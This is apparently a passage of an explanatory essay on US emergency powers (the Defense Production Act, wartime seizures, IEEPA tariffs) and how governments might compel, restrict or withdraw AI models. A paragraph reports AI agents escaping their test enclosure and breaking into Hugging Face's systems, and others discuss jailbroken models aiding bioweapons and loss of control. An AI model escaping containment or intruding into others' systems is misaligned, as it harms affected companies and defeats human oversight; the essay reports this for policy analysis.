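# Emergency Government Powers over AI Developers

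## What it means to compel an AI developer in an emergency

Emergency powers let a government act faster or more intrusively than ordinary law permits, but only while a stated condition holds, such as a war, a flood or an epidemic. States have long used them on factories, railways and power stations, and in 2026 the US government turned to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In February the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to tailor its AI model Claude to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). It threatened to do so under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone, as Kahn reported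 in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

The February threat was meant to increase the use of a model, and the June order was meant to reduce it. Both raise the question of whether a state should have such authority, and on what terms. A legislature that wants the authority available on the first day of a crisis has to enact it beforehand as a standing power, and decide then what officials may order and which companies must obey.

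### Supplying a model, withdrawing one, redirecting compute

A supply order requires a developer, meaning a company that trains and offers an AI model, to provide, share or adapt that model. A government would most naturally issue one during an attack that the model could help repel. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how AI agents find previously unnoticed software flaws, which lets defenders repair them before an attack. They also expect AI to help detect biological threats and develop medicines against them. The main reason for caution, also given in the report, is that a tool that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers, and there is little evidence on which side gains more. Because a supply order gives more people access to a capable model, the choice of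 recipient matters a good deal.

Supplying a model is a lighter burden than adapting it. Giving a national cyber-defence agency an account takes the developer little effort. An order to retrain the model or remove its safeguards forces the company's engineers to make something the company has chosen not to make.

A withdrawal order requires a developer to suspend, restrict or shut down a model already in use. It is meant for crises in which the model itself is a source of the harm, either because people are misusing it or, without misuse, because of loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case of misuse in which users jailbreak a public model, meaning they get around its safeguards, and develop biological weapons with its help. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman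 and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition than RAND's, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. A statute that used their definition would let the government order a model shut down only once the order would probably no longer work. RAND's definition is a better starting point for drafting a statute because it also covers the earlier stage, when oversight has failed but an order might still help.

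The remaining kind of order concerns compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. It addresses a shortage in which the machines that could run an urgent defensive task are busy with commercial work. The usual instrument would be a priority order, which a company must accept and fill before its other business. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes compute from data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and can be used by many people at once. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them and an inspector can count them.

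A developer that supplies a model still has the model, whereas redirected compute is taken from another customer, which may be a hospital. Sastry and colleagues treat the allocation of compute mostly as a slow way to influence which AI systems get built and by whom, and they warn that controlling it can concentrate power. Emergency reallocation is shorter in duration, but the warning still applies.

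In practice the orders overlap. A government can do little with a large model if it lacks the chips to run it, so a supply order may need a compute order alongside it. Cutting off a developer's compute has much the same effect as a withdrawal order, so a law that limits only one of these two powers does little to constrain the government.

### From the developer to the user

Which company should receive an order depends on how a model reaches its users. The first step is training, which for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They describe frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", which sets no numerical threshold. A statute would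 need a more precise definition, and legislators would need to revise it often because each new release moves the frontier.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model.

The weights of a commercial model normally sit on servers in a data centre. Some developers own their data centres and others rent capacity from a cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. The developer builds the rest of the product around the model, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. People use the product through a website or app, while other companies' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). A bank that builds an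 assistant on an API is the developer's customer, and the bank's own customers may not know whose model they are using.

| Who receives the order | What they control | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, safeguards, user accounts | Supply or change the model, restrict some users or functions, withdraw it |
| Cloud provider or data-centre operator | Chips, power, network connections | Cut off capacity or assign it to someone else |
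| Business customer | Its own product, and the tools and passwords it gives the model | End one use while others continue |
| Website that hosts downloadable weights | The public copy | Remove that copy |

The developer has the finest control over its systems, so it is the natural recipient of an emergency order. If it refuses or cannot act, the government can turn to the cloud provider. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could serve as enforcers, refusing compute to companies that break the rules or disabling a system that has become uncontrollable. They say billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell training from ordinary use and measure how much compute each consumes. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot check what data went into a model or whether anyone ran a particular safety test on it. It can therefore switch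 a workload off, but it is badly placed to judge whether the workload is dangerous. Where a developer runs its own data centre, both orders go to the same company, and the government has no independent provider to turn to if that company refuses.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, are a further complication. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) observes that control over an agent is split among the model, its tools, cloud services, the business that deployed it and the user. A stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the same problem with hardware, where a company can turn off individual servers but has no single switch for a powerful system that runs across many of them.

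Identifying the right company may take time. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their enclosure during testing, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, even a government with strong powers to order a withdrawal would not have known which company to send the order to.

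### Why nobody can recall released weights

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay with the developer. But many developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that these open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models.

A model's weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has a copy can run it on their own machines without any connection to the developer, so ordering the developer to withdraw the model would not cut them off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls release "one-directional". A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. After release it can no longer decide who gets access,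 watch for abuse or roll the model back. It can publish a corrected version, but that helps only if the people running the old one install it. People who want to use the model for harm will not, and they can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can still take a model down, which stops many casual users, though determined ones will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and modify, so most of the danger from them comes from well-resourced actors. An order to cloud providers might reach some of these actors, but it would not reach a data centre abroad. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

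An order to the developer would not bring back stolen weights either. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful system. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025. To be useful, intervention has to come before weights are stolen or published, and that is mostly a matter for ordinary regulation.

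### Neighbouring powers

Licensing is the main form such regulation could take. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes it from emergency power by timing, describing an approval system like those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors as an attempt to prevent an emergency far in advance. Licensing also makes developers wait for official approval, whereas under an emergency power they can carry on until an official tells them to stop. The United States has no general AI licence. Perez points out that Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory one.

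An emergency order to withdraw an AI model resembles a product recall, but there are two differences. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A car maker that recalls a car has to get it back from the driver, or at least into a garage, whereas a model that customers use over the internet never left the developer's servers, and the developer can end access within hours. Recall law also tends to address a defect in a particular product. An emergency power responds to a situation, and the product may be working exactly as its maker intended, as is usually the case when a government wants to requisition something.

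The government is also a customer of AI developers. In the dispute behind the February threat, Kahn reports, the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed use of AI models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A company can refuse a contract if it dislikes the terms, but it cannot refuse a valid order under the DPA. Refusing a contract becomes more like disobeying an order when the penalty is large. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work.

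Voluntary agreements can have much the same effect without a legal order. OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 because the government asked it to, and Perez attributes the government's leverage to testing agreements that developers had signed by choice. This approach is quick and flexible for officials, but it leaves courts little to examine because there is no order whose legal basis someone could challenge.

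### The six parts of an emergency power

A gas leak raises most of the issues on a smaller scale. Suppose a city ordinance lets a fire officer clear an apartment block when a meter shows gas above a fixed concentration. That reading is the *trigger*, meaning the condition that must hold and the evidence needed to show it. The *decision-maker* is the officer in charge at the scene. The *permitted measures* are moving people out, shutting off the gas and guarding the doors, but not searching the apartments for stolen goods. The order has a *duration* of 24 hours and lapses unless a new reading supports a renewal; lawyers call this kind of end date a sunset. For *review*, the officer files the reading, and the owner can challenge the order before a judge the next morning. For *compensation or restoration*, the city pays for the doors its crew broke, and residents go home once the meter shows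 that the gas has cleared.

An emergency order's trigger, duration and judicial review depend on one another. A single meter reading is decent grounds for emptying a building overnight, but poor grounds for keeping it empty until spring. A legislature can accept a loose trigger if the order expires quickly and a judge reviews it soon, but it should require much better evidence at the start for an order that lasts months.

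Perez's framework for stopping powers also addresses what can technically be stopped, who may stop it and on what evidence. It adds the question of whose knowledge counts, which is easy to miss in the gas leak case because the fire officer owns the meter and can read it. With a frontier model, the developer holds most of the evidence, and there is no agreed equivalent of the meter. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

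Existing rules are weakest on restoration. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. This gap could be filled for a withdrawal order, since the developer still has the model and can switch it back on. A supply order that transfers the model's weights is harder to undo, because the government still has its copy after the order expires unless it deletes the file, and the developer cannot easily check whether it has.

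## How governments have directed private industry in emergencies

In a crisis, a government can requisition a private firm's goods, seize its factory, or make it fill the government's order ahead of everyone else's. It can also demand information about what the firm holds and could make, or offer loans and guaranteed purchases so that the firm builds more. The United States has used all of these methods since 1917. The Defense Production Act (DPA) still provides for priority orders, information demands and financial incentives, but Congress let the Act's requisition power lapse in 1953.

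### Requisition and seizure in the two world wars

Requisition means taking goods from their owner in return for compensation. In August 1917, four months after the United States entered the First World War, the government's Emergency Fleet Corporation requisitioned more than 400 steel ships under construction in American yards. The yards kept building the ships, which now belonged to the government instead of the customers who had ordered them. Norwegian customers disputed the compensation until 1922, when an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Norway about $12 million.

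In October 1941, Congress gave the president a broader power to requisition military equipment and the materials and machinery needed to make it. The need had to be immediate, and officials had to have exhausted other ways of getting the goods on fair terms. An owner who thought the government's valuation was too low could take half the money immediately and sue for the rest, so price disputes did not delay delivery.

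The National Defense Act of 1916 let the president, in war or when war was imminent, place a compulsory order for a product with any firm that made it or could make it. If the firm refused, the government could take control of the plant, and the people responsible faced up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine. President Wilson's administration took over the railways in December 1917, the telephone and telegraph lines in July 1918, and a handful of factories. One factory belonged to the revolver maker Smith & Wesson, which had rejected a ruling by the National War Labor Board. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920, sixteen months after the fighting stopped.

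Presidents Roosevelt and Truman ordered more than forty seizures between 1941 and 1946, nearly all because of labour disputes. Three came before the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 5 June 1941, workers went on strike over pay at North American Aviation's military aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. Four days later Roosevelt ordered the War Department to take over, and about 2,500 soldiers cleared the pickets. The workers went back within days, and the company's managers kept running production under an Army officer. A federal mediation board settled the pay claim largely in the workers' favour, and the Army handed the plant back on 2 July.

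Seizure did much less for a badly run company. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which had fallen far behind on its warplane orders. It installed new managers and returned the company about a month later, but Brewster kept missing its targets, and the Navy ended its contract in 1944. Seizure worked at Inglewood because the workforce already knew how to build aircraft and only had to go back to work, but it did not fix Brewster's poor organisation of production.

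Part of the 1916 power survives in section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. The section lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, and seize the plants of firms that refuse. Truman did not use that section when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Presidents since then have relied mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA).

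### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, traces the Act to the emergency powers of the Second World War. It was meant to let the government compel private industry to produce what national defence required. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) notes that four of the Act's original seven titles have lapsed. Those four covered requisition, wage and price controls, labour disputes and consumer credit. Titles I, III and VII remain.

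Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and require firms to accept government contracts and perform them before other work, whenever he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use Title I to order an individual engineer to work.

The president must meet a stricter test to control how a material is distributed across the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship to civilians. The wording of section 101(b) ties this finding only to general civilian distribution, so an ordinary priority order needs no finding of scarcity and is much easier to issue. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a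 briefing for Congress, differs from the statute's wording in presenting the finding as a condition on all use of Title I.

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government lend money, guarantee private loans, buy goods, commit to future purchases or subsidise production. A purchase commitment is useful when a firm could expand but fears that demand will disappear before it recovers the cost of a new factory. The president must generally make a formal finding of need first, and some spending above $50 million requires notice to Congress or an act of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic.

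The US government routinely funds industry under Title III of the Defense Production Act, and in 2026 much of the money went to energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes spending from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025, including $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports up to $150 million more for oil refineries. Several of the funding announcements made in October featured Republicans in close election races.

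Title VII contains the definitions and several separate powers. Section 705 lets the government demand information, records and inspections. Bullock and colleagues explain that the Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence, though President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used it to make developers report safety-test results. Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements to meet a defence need, with protection from antitrust law. Before the government can bring competitors together, section 708 requires a finding that conditions exist which might threaten national defence. President Trump made that finding in June 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported.

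The reach of all these powers depends on what counts as "national defense", and Mehra traces how Congress has repeatedly widened the definition. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, after the oil crises, and emergency preparedness in 1994, which brought in natural disasters. After the attacks of September 2001, it added the protection of critical infrastructure, both physical and "cyber-based".

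Mehra argues that even under this definition, a president cannot use the Act for a problem confined to one region or industry unless it has wider consequences for defence. In practice this limit has been weak. One of the 2026 energy awards will help a power company upgrade 14 miles of transmission lines around Lynchburg, Virginia. Its legal basis was a presidential determination that grid equipment in general is essential to national defence. A determination about a whole category of equipment does little to establish whether a particular project needs emergency money.

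### How a priority order travels from agency to firm

The Commerce Department's regulations set out the procedure for most industrial goods, and other departments apply similar rules to food, energy, health supplies and transport. The Pentagon alone places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them for ordinary military supplies, so many defence contractors treat a rating as routine paperwork.

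If the Air Force needs radar units, the Pentagon first determines that the radar programme is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence. The contracting officer then includes in the order a priority rating, a required delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying the order for national defence use. The usual rating is DO, which puts the order ahead of all unrated work. A DX rating, reserved for the most urgent programmes, also puts it ahead of DO orders.

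The manufacturer normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In a civil emergency the deadline can be as short as six hours. If it accepts, the manufacturer must rearrange its schedule as needed to meet the delivery date. It must also put the same rating on its orders for parts, and its suppliers must do the same with their own orders. A small firm several steps down the supply chain may therefore have to delay a civilian customer's order to make a part for a radar. Passing the rating down is often the most useful part of the system, because a single missing component can stop a production line.

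A firm must reject an order that it cannot fill by the required date, and offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also reject an order that would interfere with orders it has already accepted at the same or a higher rating. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet the firm's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It cannot refuse solely because it disagrees with how the government will use the product.

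A company's right to refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply comes from the regulations, not the Act. The Act lets the president require acceptance from anyone he finds capable of performing the contract, much as the 1916 law did. An administration could therefore narrow this ground for refusal by changing the regulations, without going back to Congress. This difference between the regulations and the Act could decide whether an AI developer can refuse to build a version of its model that it has never offered.

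A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine would be too small to matter to a large company, so the pressure to comply comes from the injunction and the threat of prison for individual executives.

Obeying a government order can force a firm to break a contract with another customer. Section 707 therefore protects the firm from damages for anything that results directly or indirectly from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines sued the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering its jets late during the Vietnam War. McDonnell Douglas had been putting military work first, often at officials' informal request. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and held that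 the protection extended to informal requests.

When the government requisitions a company's output, the displaced customer usually bears the loss. Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but lost that bargain when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A drafter who wants hospitals or other displaced users to be compensated has to write that into the statute.

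### Renewals, and the Act's status at the end of 2026

The DPA has always had an expiration date. Congress usually renews it for several years at a time, but it let the Act lapse in autumn 1990, and Mehra notes that it was not in effect during the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush reproduced some of its provisions by executive order. Renewals since 2018 have been much shorter.

| Renewal | New expiry date |
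|---|---|
| August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The president signed the November 2025 renewal of the Defense Production Act six weeks late (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025), after most of the Act's powers had lapsed. The next extension was part of the annual defence bill (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The latest is a single clause in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026), which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

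At the start of December 2026, the DPA was still in force but due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. The DPA's expiry date is set in a separate clause, so a stopgap that only continued funding would still let the Act expire.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the Act that do not expire, including the protection from liability and the provision for voluntary agreements. If the rest of the Act lapsed in December, a firm that had obeyed an order in November would still have its defence against customers' lawsuits. But the government could not issue a new Title I order and would have to rely on narrower laws such as the Selective Service Act.

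Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the DPA to September 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. In June Representative Warren Davidson tried to attach it to the annual defence bill (Davidson, 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). As of August it had no companion bill in the Senate. The new condition would be a real change, because at present the president needs only to judge that an order would promote national defence. But the president would still be the one to declare a national emergency, so the condition would do less to restrain an administration determined to use the power than a cautious one.

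### Ventilators and masks in 2020

In March 2020 hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators for patients with COVID-19. General Motors (GM) had never made ventilators, but it had already begun working with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker, and they planned to build Ventec's design at a GM plant in Kokomo, Indiana. On 27 March President Trump directed the health department to use the Defense Production Act to make GM accept and prioritise ventilator contracts. He said the company was wasting time in negotiations. GM replied that it and its partners had been working around the clock for more than a week.

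On 8 April the department signed a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, about $16,300 each, with delivery due by the end of August. GM and Ventec met the deadline. By then doctors had needed far fewer ventilators than the spring forecasts implied, and many of the machines went into the national stockpile.

GM and Ventec had chosen the plant and begun lining up parts before the president acted, so compulsion did not start this work, though it may have hastened the signing of the contract. Its clearer contribution was the priority rating, which moved the companies ahead of other buyers for components. The rating could have mattered a good deal because Ventec's machine had roughly 700 parts, but nobody can say how many weeks it saved.

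3M was already making N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, as fast as it could, and had doubled its worldwide output since January. On 2 April Trump directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency to use the DPA to acquire as many as it thought appropriate. The administration also asked 3M to stop exporting respirators from the United States to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that health workers there depended on them and that other countries might retaliate. On 6 April the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and continue the exports.

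An order could not make a factory at full capacity produce more that week, so the argument was about who would get the masks. To expand production, the Pentagon used Title III later in April to award $133 million to 3M and two other manufacturers, aiming to add 39 million masks over 90 days. 3M's U.S. output rose from about 35 million masks a month in the spring to about 95 million a month by the end of the year. Some of that growth was under way before the order, and federal purchases encouraged the rest.

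### Infant formula in 2022

In February 2022 Abbott closed a plant in Sturgis, Michigan, because of contamination. The plant made roughly a fifth of the country's infant formula, and by early May 43% of formula products were out of stock, according to the retail tracker Datasembly. President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act on 18 May. The first orders, issued four days later, gave Abbott and its competitor Reckitt priority for supplies such as sugar, corn syrup and filters.

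Shelves continued to empty, and Datasembly's out-of-stock figure reached 74% by the end of May. Abbott restarted the plant in early June, but a flood soon closed it again until July. Meanwhile, the government flew in formula from abroad, and regulators relaxed the rules on foreign brands. Those measures added finished formula, which parents lacked. Priority access to ingredients could help other factories run longer hours, but it could not replace the Abbott plant's lost output.

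Critics also doubted that the Act applied. Mehra argues that store brands were a safe substitute for many families and that the shortage had no real connection with national defence. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion piece by two analysts from the Americans for Prosperity network, blames federal regulation for the shortage and points out that the orders made other buyers of the same ingredients wait. Their point about regulation is a good reason to reform the formula market, but a government still has to decide what to do once the shelves are empty. The delays matter more to that decision, because an order can make other buyers wait even when it does little for the people it is meant to help.

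### What carries over to an AI model

In each of these modern cases, the government wanted a physical product that was in short supply. It dealt with firms that could make the product. The government or the firms' customers paid for what was delivered, and officials could count it.

An AI model fits this pattern only in part. As long as the developer has enough compute, it can add a user without taking the model away from anyone else, so a priority rating would not get a customer served sooner. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about terms of use, and more production would not have resolved it.

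A developer can supply a model that it already offers. It is less certain that it can supply an adapted one, because retraining can fail or damage the model's other abilities, and the work depends on specialists whom Title I cannot compel. GM could build ventilators to Ventec's proven design, but a developer ordered to make a new version of its model may have no proven design to follow. If its staff resign, the government could struggle to get the work done, as it did at Brewster, rather than restart it quickly, as it did at Inglewood.

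Setting a payment for access to a model is straightforward because developers publish their prices. Model weights have no regular market price, and a fair price would have to reflect the risk that the government's copy leaks or that officials keep using it after the emergency. Following the wartime practice of delivering first and arguing about compensation later would get the weights to the government quickly, but money paid after a lawsuit would not restore the developer's exclusive control.

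Compute is a much closer match to these cases, since it is physical and sometimes scarce, and its owners already rent it out at known prices. The cases offer the weakest precedent for a withdrawal order, because in all of them the government wanted more of a product and was willing to pay for it.

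## How emergency powers have been misused and restrained

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) explains that US presidents get emergency powers mainly from Congress, not the Constitution. Presidents can misuse these powers in several ways. They can act without a law authorizing them, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. They can use an emergency law for a purpose Congress did not write it for, as Trump did with tariffs in 2025. They can also keep an emergency in effect for decades after the crisis has passed.

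### The steel seizure of 1952

The contracts between the steelworkers' union and the main American steel companies expired at the end of 1951. The country was fighting in Korea, and officials feared a strike would cut off the supply of weapons. A federal board recommended a pay rise, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices, and the union called a strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

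Truman could instead have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft–Hartley Act, a labour law of 1947. The DPA also still contained its requisition power, although Rosenzweig writes in *State of Permanent Fake Emergency* that Congress had made it "very narrow and deliberately cumbersome". The government's lawyers told the courts that the DPA procedure would take too long, and relied on the president's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

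The companies sued and won in the district court three weeks after the seizure. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered a power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

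Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and judges now rely on his opinion more than on Black's. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he has only his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events.
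- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson judged Truman's power to seize the steel mills to be at its "lowest ebb" because Truman had not followed the procedures Congress had set for taking over private property. His reasoning gives even legislators who distrust the president a reason to write an emergency power over AI. If no statute dealt with withdrawing a model, a president who ordered a withdrawal could claim to be in the "zone of twilight", where the president's authority is uncertain. If Congress had set conditions for such an order, a president who ignored them would be in the weakest legal position.

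### Tariffs under a sanctions law

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to let presidents respond to foreign threats with economic measures. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block property and "regulate" imports, among other things, but only to deal with that threat. For nearly fifty years presidents used the Act mostly for sanctions, and none used it to impose a tariff.

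In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The rates included 10% on imports from all trading partners and up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. Rosenzweig objects that many of the trade deficits are hard to call unusual because they had existed for decades.

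The Supreme Court struck the tariffs down on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). IEEPA lists many actions a president may take on foreign property and trade, but imposing tariffs is not one of them. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and a tariff is a tax. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a law firm's summary, treats the distinction between regulating and taxing as central to the opinion.

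Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also applied the "major questions" doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. They saw no reason to exempt emergency statutes from it. That part of the opinion had only three votes, as TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* notes, because the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports.

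Under either approach, general wording in an AI statute is risky. If a law let an official "regulate" AI models in an emergency, a court would have to decide whether that covered an order to retrain one, and the government might well lose, possibly during a real crisis. Drafters who want officials to have that power should list it explicitly in the statute.

The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. Trump had also declared an emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. After the ruling, he removed those tariffs but kept the emergency in place, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. He turned to a 1974 trade law for his general tariffs. That law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress agrees to more.

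American judges are much more willing to decide what an emergency law means than whether the emergency is real. Rosenzweig gives the example of Washington, D.C., where Trump declared a crime emergency in August 2025 and took temporary control of the city's police, although violent crime had fallen by 25% over the previous six months. No court tested the claim. When Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles, a federal appeals court held that judges should defer to his view of the facts. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let a similar deployment to Chicago go ahead, but it based its decision on the meaning of "regular forces" in the statute.

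Presidents of both parties have used emergency laws for wider policy aims. In 2023 the Supreme Court stopped President Biden from cancelling about $430 billion of student debt under a law meant for wars and national emergencies. Chachko and Linos argue in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that such uses can sometimes be legitimate. Their test requires agreement across party lines, a time limit and no disproportionate burden on vulnerable groups. They conclude that Biden's debt plan and Trump's border wall fail this test, while President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes. Requiring broad agreement would make partisan abuse harder. But judges are badly placed to measure political support in the first days of a crisis, whereas they can read a statute immediately.

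### Emergencies that never end

On 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The United States has therefore been under at least one national emergency continuously for 47 years.

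Most of the others have lasted too. Fortune (2019) reported that 31 of the 58 national emergencies presidents had declared since 1979 were still in force. Little puts the number in force at around 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to an analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review, presidents from 1981 until then had declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in his first month back.

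Later counts of active emergencies differ slightly. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48. Surf Wiki's *List of national emergencies in the United States* gives 51 for July 2025, but its own totals of 90 declared and 42 expired leave 48. Trump has since declared more, including one over Cuba, so the number at the end of 2026 is probably around 50.

Some long-running emergencies are less sinister than they sound. IEEPA, the main legal basis for American sanctions, works only while an emergency is in force, so keeping sanctions on North Korea for twenty years requires keeping an emergency in force for twenty years. Congress could have avoided this by passing a separate law for long-term sanctions.

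The danger is that an old emergency can support a new use of power. In October 2017, President Trump relied on the emergency declared after the September 2001 attacks to let the Air Force recall up to 1,000 retired pilots. The pilot shortage was a real problem, but it was a staffing problem, and the attacks had happened sixteen years earlier.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

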